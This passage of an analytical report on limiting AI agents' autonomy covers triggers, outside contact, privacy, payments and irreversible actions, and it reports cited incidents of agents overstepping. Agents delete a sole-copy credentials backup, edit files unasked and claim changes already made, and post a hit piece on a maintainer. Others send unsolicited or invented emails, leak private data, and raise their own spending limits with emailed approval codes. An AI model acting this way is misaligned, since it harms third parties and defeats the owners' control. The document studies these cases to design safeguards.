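Doing the work later can avoid the interruption altogether. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. They accepted help in 27% of cases when it was correct but competed with their current work, and in 98% when it was prepared overnight, even though the overnight work needed correcting in the morning. The scenarios were imaginary, so the gap may be a different size in a real office. The result still supports setting when an agent may work separately from when it may interrupt. The surveyors could let their agent draft payment reminders at night and show them to the manager in one list at nine.

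Unrequested help may be no more welcome when an agent offers it first than when it gives it automatically. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation when ChatGPT either helped at their request or volunteered help. In two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, volunteered help made people feel less competent and independent than requested help did, and less willing to accept it. Offering help and waiting for an answer was not significantly better than helping automatically. The interruption seems to be part of the problem. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players objected to a game assistant's unrequested advice, but several of them liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

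Acting against a stated wish does more lasting damage to trust. In one scenario from Oh and colleagues' survey, a user tells the agent always to confirm before adding review sessions to the calendar. The agent later adds a sensible session that clashes with nothing, and reports it afterwards. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after a lapse like this and rose by only 1.27 when the agent respected the user's wishes again. A manager who has set the agent to suggest is therefore unlikely to forgive it for acting just because the result was good.

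A cap on questions can cause this kind of lapse. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with an interruption budget, which limits how often they may ask the user optional questions. Once the budget is used up, the agent proceeds without asking. That can be reasonable during a requested task, when the user is waiting for a result. If nobody requested the task, the agent should drop it or save it for the next morning's list.

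### Extra steps in a requested task

An ordinary request can lead an agent to do unrequested work, even without a schedule or a prediction. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four programming agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a live system's access credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

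The full test had 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never went beyond it. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. They treat this as a measurement problem, since a test that states the boundary no longer measures whether an agent can infer it. For deployers, the result also suggests that a sentence about scope prevents many oversteps.

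How often an agent overstepped depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same Claude model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

These rates don't show how often agents overstep in daily use, because every scenario contained a temptation. The same is true of *SNARE* (2026), which generated scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and found it in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested something closer to ordinary work. They continued 100 real programming sessions with a model playing the user and asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the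 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change. A human check suggested that some of the edits were trivial, affecting only comments or notes.

For the surveyors, the equivalent would be a manager who asks why an invoice lists two site visits and finds that the agent has changed it to one. A setting that forbids extra steps would prevent this, but software could enforce it only with a record of what the task included, because the agent makes the same tool call whether or not the manager requested the correction. The firm can give each task a scope that software can check, such as one folder, six addressees and one booking. The agent can then only suggest actions outside that scope. Within it, the firm has to rely on the model's judgement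 and on the limits for particular actions.

### Schedules and triggers

Software can control a scheduled start much more easily, because something outside the model has to trigger it. Anthropic introduced routines for Claude Code in April 2026. A routine is a saved prompt together with the code repositories and connected services it may use. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes three ways to start one: on a schedule, by a call from another program, or after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub. Routines run on Anthropic's computers, so closing the user's laptop doesn't stop them. Anthropic also offers local scheduled tasks, which start only while the app is open and the user's computer is awake.

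With Claude Tag, users can arrange similar standing work from a chat channel, such as having Claude watch the channel. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, they can list this work and pause it. The list is important because people forget what they set up months ago.

*Claude Code Routines*, a guide on a personal website, explains that a routine runs commands and uses connected services without asking for approval. Nobody may be there to answer during a run, so for most actions the user has to choose between *allow* and *never* in advance, mainly by deciding which services to connect. The guide also describes hourly caps, after which further events don't start runs. A user can still limit the result to a draft. In one of Anthropic's examples, a weekly task looks for outdated documentation and proposes corrections for an editor to review.

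All these routines carry out work that a user requested in advance. A manager who schedules a list of unpaid invoices for every Monday has chosen both the time and the task. If the manager instead has the agent wake every hour and deal with whatever needs attention, the agent also chooses the task, which brings back all the difficulties of guessing what the manager wants. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source AI companion and assistant projects and found this second arrangement in both kinds. A timer wakes the model, which then decides whether to write a note, revise its record of the user or send a message. Some projects use code to stop the agent from contacting a user who has asked it not to, while others rely only on a line in the prompt.

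Starting work therefore meets the conditions for a separate setting. The firm can switch off a timer or trigger without changing anything else the agent may do, and many people would want an agent that works hard on request but never starts by itself. The setting should list the permitted triggers and state whether each one starts a fixed or an open task. For open tasks, the agent should by default only make suggestions or drafts. The setting matters most for products that can also act directly on the outside world. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products based on public documents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider browser agents riskier than chat-based ones because they can run in the background, respond to events and make transactions.

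### Running time

A limit on running time is easy to enforce, since software can stop any process after an hour or a hundred steps. Longer runs also carry more risk. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a 50-step run would have about a 5% chance of at least one error, and a 500-step run about 39%.

The harm those errors do depends on what the agent may do during the run. An agent that spends the night reading files and writing drafts can waste computing time and leave the manager with a bad report. With access to the payment card and the client list, it could do far more damage in two minutes. Time is also a poor measure of activity, because an agent can send 200 emails in a minute or spend six hours waiting for one reply. Running time causes no distinct kind of harm, so it works better as a limit on the other freedoms than as a separate dimension.

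Checks tied to consequences are more useful than time-based ones. The surveyors could have the agent pause after sending ten emails or spending £200, but let it read and draft for as long as the job takes. A time limit is still useful in case a run gets stuck in a loop.

Standing work also needs an end date, because the permission may last for years even if each run is short. A routine that chases unpaid bills every Friday could lapse at the end of the quarter unless someone renews it. By then the manager who set it up may have left, and the firm may have agreed to different terms with its clients.

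## Contact with other people and disclosure of private information

If the surveyors' agent drafts a payment reminder with the wrong sum and leaves it in a folder, the manager can correct it before anyone else sees it. Once the agent sends it, a client spends time on it and may pay the wrong amount. Unlike the manager, the client never chose to deal with an agent. The letter also carries the firm's name, so the client will hold the firm to it. The manager can send a correction but can't undo what the client has already done with the letter.

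### A thank-you email and a hostile blog post

In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents built on several companies' models each have a computer and an email account. In the week of Christmas 2025, Sage told the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as possible. Only acts that recipients confirmed they appreciated would count, according to the opening message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to software developers and educators.

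One of them went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded with a furious public post. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email. It sent the message about six minutes later, and nobody at Sage had reviewed it.

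A rule about recipients would have stopped this email. Sage adopted one the next day, forbidding the agents to email anyone who had not written to them first. It later replaced the ban with an approval step, described in Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent submits the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this step because the agents often overestimated or ignored that value.

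In the second case, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun asked to add a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a public blog post it had written about him. In the post, which 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes, the agent named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping".

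The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, reproduces the operator's statement. In it, the operator says they had told the agent to blog frequently, had usually answered its reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me", and had not read the post before it appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent.

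If the operator's account is true, an *ask* setting for public posts would have held the article back until the operator had read it. The operator had restricted a different dimension, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. This did not protect the people the agent wrote about. The agent's instructions also included a rule against being obnoxious, which evidently did not prevent the post. If the operator directed the attack, no setting under their control would have helped.

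### Controls on messages and posts

These cases call for different controls, so a single setting of *allow*, *ask* or *never* for all contact is too coarse. The surveyors' firm could reasonably let its agent write to existing clients, require it to ask before writing to strangers, and forbid it to post publicly.

A control on recipients can specify individuals, whole organisations or a relationship, such as people who have written first. It has to cover every channel. When Sage banned unsolicited emails, the agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and Sage had to ban those too. Willison first thought Sage should have disabled the agents' mail accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. The surveyors' agent could also reach a stranger through a contact form or a calendar invitation.

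Letting an agent draft messages but not send them means a person sees the text first. For an agent that can send, it also matters whether sending is the default. One companion program that Feng and colleagues inspected sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the output contains a marker for staying silent. A mistake in that program produces an odd notification, but the same design in the surveyors' mail tool could send half-finished text to a client. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which nothing goes out unless the model's output explicitly calls for sending it.

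Even a user who doesn't want to approve messages needs a record of them. Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who gave her AI companion email access to write to pen pals, partly so she wouldn't have to read the letters, which she saw as part of the agent's own life. But the pen pals were real people, and the researchers conclude that messages to third parties should remain open to inspection however the user sees the relationship.

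Public posts need their own setting because a list of permitted recipients doesn't cover them. The article about Shambaugh, for example, wasn't addressed to him. A post can also reveal private information about the user. Another interviewee found that her agent had mentioned her occupation in a forum, and she had it delete and revise the post. She had an informal understanding with the agent that it would consult her, but apparently no software enforced this.

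A limit on volume reduces the total nuisance but doesn't protect any particular person. Pike was the third person that agent had thanked that day, so a cap of ten emails would not have spared him. A cap would have mattered more a few weeks earlier, when AI Village's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions, though most also went to invented addresses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends hard limits on an agent's rate of action but notes that the threshold is hard to choose. For the surveyors, for example, fifty emails in an hour would be normal when the office moves but alarming on any other day.

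The last control is whether the agent must identify itself as an AI. The email to Pike did so in its signature and in a notice at the end, but it was still unwelcome. A label lets recipients judge how far to rely on a message and whether to answer it, but it does not prevent the message from reaching them. The label should also name whoever is responsible. Willison saw several people blame Anthropic for the email because it was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had no part in the experiment. The surveyors' agent could sign as an AI agent writing for the firm and give the manager's telephone number. A user may want to omit the label to make a letter seem more personal, which is a reason not to let the user alone decide.

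### Reading, sending and the combination

Reading private information needs a separate setting from sending it because an agent may have to read much more than it sends. To email someone the date of a free afternoon, an agent has to look through a calendar that includes medical appointments, but the email only needs the date. Reading also carries some risk even if the agent sends nothing. If the model runs on the provider's computers, whatever the agent reads leaves the firm, and an agent with long-term memory may bring it into a later task.

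Two separate settings still can't prevent every leak. Suppose the firm has a fee file for each of its six clients and asks the agent to send each client its own figures. The agent needs permission to read all six files and write to all six clients. That allows 36 combinations of file and recipient, of which only six are proper. Each of the other thirty would show one client what another pays. If the firm tightened either setting enough to rule those out, the agent could not do the job.

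Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. For example, a client may tell surveyors about a planned sale so that they can value the building. The agent follows the norm if it passes this to the colleague doing the valuation, but breaks it if it tells the building's tenant, even though the agent was allowed to read the information.

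*AgentCIScope* (2026) applies the theory to agents and describes a typical failure, in which an agent retrieves sensitive information and then discloses it unnecessarily. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate ordinary applications, using everyday requests and no attacker. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were among those that leaked most. The test deliberately used hard scenarios, so the rates are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting leaks in an office. In this test, countermeasures that needed no retraining cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also raised the agents' usefulness by 16 to 23 points.

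Telling an agent to be discreet isn't enough by itself. Reid and colleagues cite a test of multi-party meeting summaries in which agents leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40% despite explicit privacy instructions. They explain that developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of who is entitled to know what.

Their report lists several controls that restrict the combination of reading and sending:

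- The firm can start a fresh run for each client, with access to that client's file only. If each run may also write only to that client, just the six proper combinations remain.
- The agent can write with placeholders, such as "fee for client A", without seeing the figures. Separate software fills in each value after checking that the addressee may have it.
- The agent can write a short program to process the data. The software that runs the program tracks where each item came from and blocks transfers to the wrong destination.
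- A filter can inspect outgoing text. It works best on structured items such as account numbers, because a sentence can give away a secret in too many ways for a filter to recognise.

The surveyors could easily use fresh runs for the fee letters. They would have more trouble with a task that needs several clients' files at once, such as advising one client whether its fees are typical. A person would then have to check what the answer reveals about the other clients.

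The agent can also consult the user. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested a method that checks planned information flows before the agent acts. Adding user consultation improved the privacy results further, but frequent consultation removed much of the agent's autonomy.

### Predicting what users would permit

Software could ask users for permission less often if it could predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with a vignette study, in which people respond to short imagined situations. They had 205 adults in the United States train a fictional personal assistant in scenarios that covered 21 tools and eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. Each participant answered 20 permission questions by choosing always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant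 also requested data that the task did not need.

Participants' preferences about sharing varied greatly by area of life. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Even within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held passport scans and visas. Older participants gave fewer standing permissions, and those who knew more about AI and used it more were more willing to share. Men and women did not differ substantially.

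Participants were not very good at sharing only what the task required. None made the appropriate choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. Participants refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it. They made these mistakes even though every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. A manager who approves an agent's request for a file may therefore be relying mainly on the agent's judgement that it needs the file.

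Wu and colleagues predicted the choices by giving a language model each person's earlier decisions, together with recommendations based on people who had decided similarly. The model was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always answered "share" would have scored 69%, because 69% of the decisions in the data were to share. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model scored slightly less, 66.9%. Answers to between one and four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 points.

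The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy, because it would have shared 15.2% of the items that people wanted to withhold. When it acted only if highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Wu and colleagues also trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied to one occasion only, so the results don't show whether software can predict when someone would rather be asked.

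Such a predictor could fill in routine answers about a user's own music or meeting preferences, but it would be a poor way to handle the surveyors' salary sheet. The study asked people about their own data, and the office manager's habits are not evidence of what colleagues would accept for theirs.

### When contact is the task

Strict controls on contact can make an agent useless, because contact is often the purpose of the task. The surveyors' agent can't arrange a client meeting without writing to clients. Sage wanted to see whether its agents could run a shop or organise an event, so it gave them email accounts. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing an agent's scope makes it less general, and they consider a narrow scope best suited to straightforward work such as standard customer enquiries.

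A list of allowed recipients answers much of this objection. For the quarterly meeting, the manager approves six addresses once, and the agent can then send invitations, reminders and directions without asking again. The same list would have stopped the email to Pike. The list takes little effort because the names come with the task.

The list works less well when the task is to find someone new. If the manager wants quotes from three unfamiliar caterers, nobody can list them beforehand. The firm can set the first message to any new address to *ask*, and allow the rest of the exchange once the manager has approved that message. AI Village similarly lets agents reply without approval to anyone who wrote to them. An office with confidential files should not add people to the list just because they sent an email, since a stranger could write in and request the figures.

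People an agent is allowed to contact still need protection from bad messages. Willison quotes an account of an agent running a café in Stockholm that often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders when it had made a mistake. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police returned the application for revision. Any sensible list of permitted contacts for a café would include suppliers and the licensing authority. A limit of one unapproved message per supplier per day would have stopped most of the repeated emails, and a person checking the application might have noticed that the sketch was invented.

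## Spending and other commitments

Spending is the easiest part of an agent's autonomy to limit. Any manager understands a limit stated in money, and payment systems already enforce such limits outside the agent. Software can also keep a running total of what the agent spends. A running total of emails would not be useful, because one email may do more harm than nine others.

### Controls on payments

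A firm can combine five controls, and each leaves a gap that another can narrow:

| Control | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | Nothing above $50 | Many small payments |
| Cumulative limit | No more than $100 a day | A bad purchase within the total |
| Permitted sellers or categories | Three named caterers, or train tickets only | The wrong item from a permitted seller |
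| Expiry | Permission ends on Friday | Anything the agent buys before Friday |
| Approval above a threshold | A person approves anything above $30 | Purchases below the threshold, and careless approvals |

A per-payment limit is weak by itself. If it is $50 and the agent can make 200 payments a day, the agent can spend $10,000 daily without breaking it. With a cumulative limit of $100 a day, if the agent starts buying the wrong things on a Friday and nobody notices for three days, the firm loses at most $300. The maximum loss is the limit for each period multiplied by the number of periods before somebody checks. A firm that reads its card statement once a month could therefore lose about $3,000 under the same limit.

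A cumulative limit works only if one party sees every payment. An agent with a card and a prepaid wallet, each limited to $100 a day, can spend $200 a day. An agent can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting a payment. If the threshold is $100, it could pay for a $180 order in two parts of $90 without asking, unless the software adds up payments to the same seller.

An approval requirement also fails if the agent can supply the approval itself. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found agents raising their own cryptocurrency spending limits with approval codes sent by email. Approval must therefore come through a channel the agent cannot use. The surveyors' agent reads the manager's mailbox, so it could use a code sent there to approve its own requests. A fingerprint check on the manager's phone would prevent this, provided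 the agent can't operate the phone.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. AP2 uses digitally signed records, called mandates, to let sellers and payment companies check that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The signature shows whether a mandate was changed after signing and which key signed it.

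A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Each has an open form, which states conditions for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one finished order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the older names, Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold trainers that an agent buys while the user is away. The purchase goes through these steps:

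1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts the conditions. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or similar check.
2. That software signs the *open Checkout Mandate*, which proves that this agent has authority to buy this model of shoe from this seller. It also signs the *open Payment Mandate*, which proves that the agent may pay that seller up to $200 for that purchase. In the sample, both expire after an hour.
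3. The agent fills a basket. The seller signs the finished order, which fixes the shoes, the price of $199 and the 30-day returns policy.
4. The agent signs the *closed Checkout Mandate*, which proves that the authorised agent accepted exactly this order. It also signs the *closed Payment Mandate*, which proves that it authorised $199 for this order and no other.
5. The company that holds the user's card details compares the two Payment Mandates. If the payment meets the conditions, the company issues a payment token, a substitute for the card details that works only for this purchase.
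6. The seller compares the order with the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks the payment. Each returns a signed receipt.

A user who is present at the end can approve the finished order directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. A seller that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can also bring the user back to decide.

AP2 lets the agent's provider add the first signature on the user's behalf, as happens in the sample. The seller then has to trust that the provider showed the user the conditions.

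AP2 assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message takes over an agent's behaviour. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and leaves all the checking to ordinary software. An agent that falls for a planted advertisement may still choose bad shoes, but it can't pay $5,000 or buy from another shop.

Protection against paying twice is weaker. AP2 forbids an agent to use one open mandate for a second order unless the first has failed, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the agent's own software. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. For repeated purchases, a user can set a total budget, a frequency such as monthly and a maximum number of payments, and someone outside the agent then has to keep count. AP2 also has conditions for named sellers and specific items but not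 for whole categories of goods, though developers can add their own.

### Wallets and card schemes in late 2026

Products on sale are more cautious than the protocol. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026, starting with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the user's actual card details. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then supplies a payment token, and the approval leaves a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

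The wallet thus has an approval threshold of zero. OpenAI expects to relax this, and according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), users will likely delegate purchases by setting spending limits, categories and time periods.

The card networks are building schemes of their own:

- **Visa** expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. At that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's product page described its system as still "in the process of deployment".
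- **Mastercard** has announced agents that buy services for businesses. In its example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to pay web and advertising companies for a launch campaign, which is close to what the surveyors want.
- **American Express** released a developer kit in April 2026. The Paypers lists five services in it, including one that registers agents and another that records what the cardholder meant to buy. The company also plans "granular" spending controls in its app, according to This Week in Fintech.

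A prepaid wallet is simpler than any of these. With MoonPay's PayBox, a user loads money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent can then spend it (Fortune, July 2026). The balance acts as a cumulative limit unless the user sets up automatic top-ups.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

An agent can stay within all these limits and still buy the wrong thing. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that gives its agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counter-offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

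Existing card protection fits this case badly because nothing was defective. OpenAI preserves that protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and leaves returns to the seller. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, finds no rule that assigns the loss among the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. Until someone agrees to refund the money, the family bears the loss because it has already paid.

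American Express's Agent Purchase Protection goes further than the usual card protection by covering charges that result from a registered agent's error. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, limits the protection to eligible errors on US credit cards that the company issues. The agent must use the company's developer kit, and American Express must have received the cardholder's authenticated purchase intent. The detail in the recorded intent is therefore important. A family would have a much better argument about the flights if their record gave the dates of the holiday than if it gave only a budget.

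Signed mandates provide evidence, but they don't determine who pays. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves dispute resolution out of its scope. Purchases made without such mandates may not leave usable evidence at all. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one, but it orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the user had given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system.

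A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also have the national standards institute identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it wouldn't expressly require records to be linked across the companies involved.

Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears losses, for example by charging whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Under that rule, the provider would probably pay for a misread date and the seller's side for a hidden change in terms. The card industry set a precedent when it moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted the chip. But anyone can see whether a shop has a chip reader, while a misreading and an ambiguous instruction can look alike afterwards. For now, the surveyors should set the cumulative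 limit at a sum they could afford to lose.

### What a spending limit misses

The simplest gap in a spending limit is that an agent can make a poor choice within budget, and lowering the limit only makes that choice cheaper. Conditions about quality can help where software can check them. Wagman suggests "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would have stopped the agent from booking the flights on its own. A rule like this would have prevented the hotel booking only if the family had thought to specify a distance from the beach.

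Subscriptions get past a spending limit because the first payment is small. If the surveyors' agent signs up for a £15 monthly mapping service, the payment is well under a £200 limit, but the firm will pay £180 in the first year. AP2's rules on repeated payments restrict how often the agent may pay, not the seller's right to renew a plan. The firm should have the software compare the limit with the cost of the whole minimum term.

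Some commitments involve no payment when the agent makes them. The surveyors' agent could accept a caterer's quote by email, sign a three-year photocopier lease at £90 a month (£3,240 in total), or tell an unhappy client that the firm will refund the survey fee. The payment software can't block these commitments, and by the time an invoice or a claim arrives, the other side is already relying on the agreement.

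Computing costs come on a separate bill. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a shift in programming work from fixed licences to charges that vary with the text a model processes, its tools, its repeated attempts and the rework. In one test of long programming tasks, each attempt used an average of 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, an attempt would cost about $54, whether or not it succeeded. Because the harm is still a loss of money, computing needs a second budget within the spending setting rather than its own dimension. The provider's billing system can enforce that budget.

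A cheap purchase may also give the agent new powers. For a few pounds it could buy a second email account or access to a database of home addresses, and so get round the firm's limits on contact and private information. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to buy something from permission to use it, so a valid payment isn't enough to authorise use. The surveyors could let the agent order software but have the manager connect it.

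### A separate setting for commitments

Binding commitments should have their own setting, separate from payments. A firm may want an agent to pay for taxis but never sign a contract, or to make free, cancellable bookings but never spend money. A bad commitment also does a different kind of harm from a bad payment, because the firm then owes something in the future, perhaps of unknown size, to someone who has begun to plan around it. The setting should be easy to understand, since any manager knows the difference between requesting a quote and accepting one.

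Enforcement is the weakest part of the case. Software can hold an electronic signature, a booking form or a click on "accept terms" until a person approves it. An ordinary email is harder to catch, because "That works for us, see you Thursday" may accept an offer without any word a filter would recognise. The firm can reduce the risk by having the agent request quotes from a fixed template and leave replies to offers as drafts. For refunds, it can give the agent a tool with its own limit and have the software write the confirmation once the refund has gone through, so the agent doesn't need to promise money in its own words.

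For the surveyors, *allow* would suit bookings they can cancel for free, and *never* would suit leases and loans. Commitments in between should start at *ask*, and the approval screen should show the total cost over the full term and the cost of leaving early.

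## Irreversible actions

Signing a bad three-year lease is a worse mistake than ordering a bad lunch because the firm can't easily get out of the lease. The surveyors' agent could make other lasting mistakes, such as paying a non-refundable deposit, showing one client what another pays, or deleting the only copy of a set of site photographs. Irreversibility could be another dimension alongside the firm's existing settings for payments and messages, or it could be a property that any action can have.

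### Degrees of reversibility

Few mistakes are either perfectly reversible or completely permanent. Five degrees cover most of what an office agent does:

| Degree | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversible at no cost | Adding a calendar entry that nobody else has seen |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a room with a £40 cancellation fee |
| Reversible within a time window | Deleting a file from a drive that keeps deleted files for 30 days |
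| Reversible with someone else's help | Paying the wrong account, if the bank can recall the money |
| Never reversible | Emailing a client another client's fees |

An action can become less reversible over time. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, restoring one is easy within that period and impossible afterward, so the delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a similar scale for agents' tools, with five classes: R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable at a known cost), R3 (hard to recover, often because recovery takes another person) and R4 (irreversible). An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. An action therefore doesn't count as restorable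 if a client has already read the wrong version, even if the log of changes is complete.

Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because messages usually fail the condition about outsiders.

Even reading can permanently remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which looking at something rules out a change that the agent needs to make. Similarly, some mail systems let a sender recall a message only until the recipient opens it.

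### A dimension or a property

The best argument for a separate setting for irreversible actions is that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Suppose the surveyors connect their agent to the service that manages the firm's web address, and the agent gives up the address while tidying old accounts. A stranger could then register it. The agent hasn't paid anyone, written to anyone or disclosed anything, so none of the firm's other settings applies. A rule that the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible would have covered the new tool from the first day. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible unless a trusted description of the tool supports a lower classification.

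The argument against a separate setting for irreversible actions is that it overlaps with the others. The payment limit already covers a non-refundable deposit. Nearly every email is, strictly speaking, irreversible, so a firm that set irreversible actions to *never* would also forbid its agent to email clients.

Waghmare and Sufi's own test suggests the overlap is large. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their reversibility guard would have done so 1,904 times, and a cruder rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so 1,895 times. The guard did better against attacks, stopping all 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the cruder rule stopped 18. But all 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak, which a disclosure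 setting could also do.

Irreversibility also fits the conditions for a separate setting poorly. It makes a loss of money, privacy or records permanent rather than causing a distinct kind of harm. Software can enforce a limit on irreversible actions only if someone has identified them. Irreversibility is more useful as a rule across the other settings. If an action is irreversible, *allow* becomes *ask* unless the manager has made an exception, such as for invitations to the six clients. The same rule can cover unfamiliar tools.

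Deleting and overwriting records should have their own setting, because no other dimension covers them. These actions cause a distinct kind of loss, software can pause them before they run, and a manager may well want an agent that writes new files freely but never removes old ones.

### Measuring side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, tried to measure lasting damage without listing everything an agent shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase in its path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

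total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the world now differs from a baseline, and β determines how heavily that difference counts. The penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. However, it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much the agent has reduced its access to every possible state of the world:

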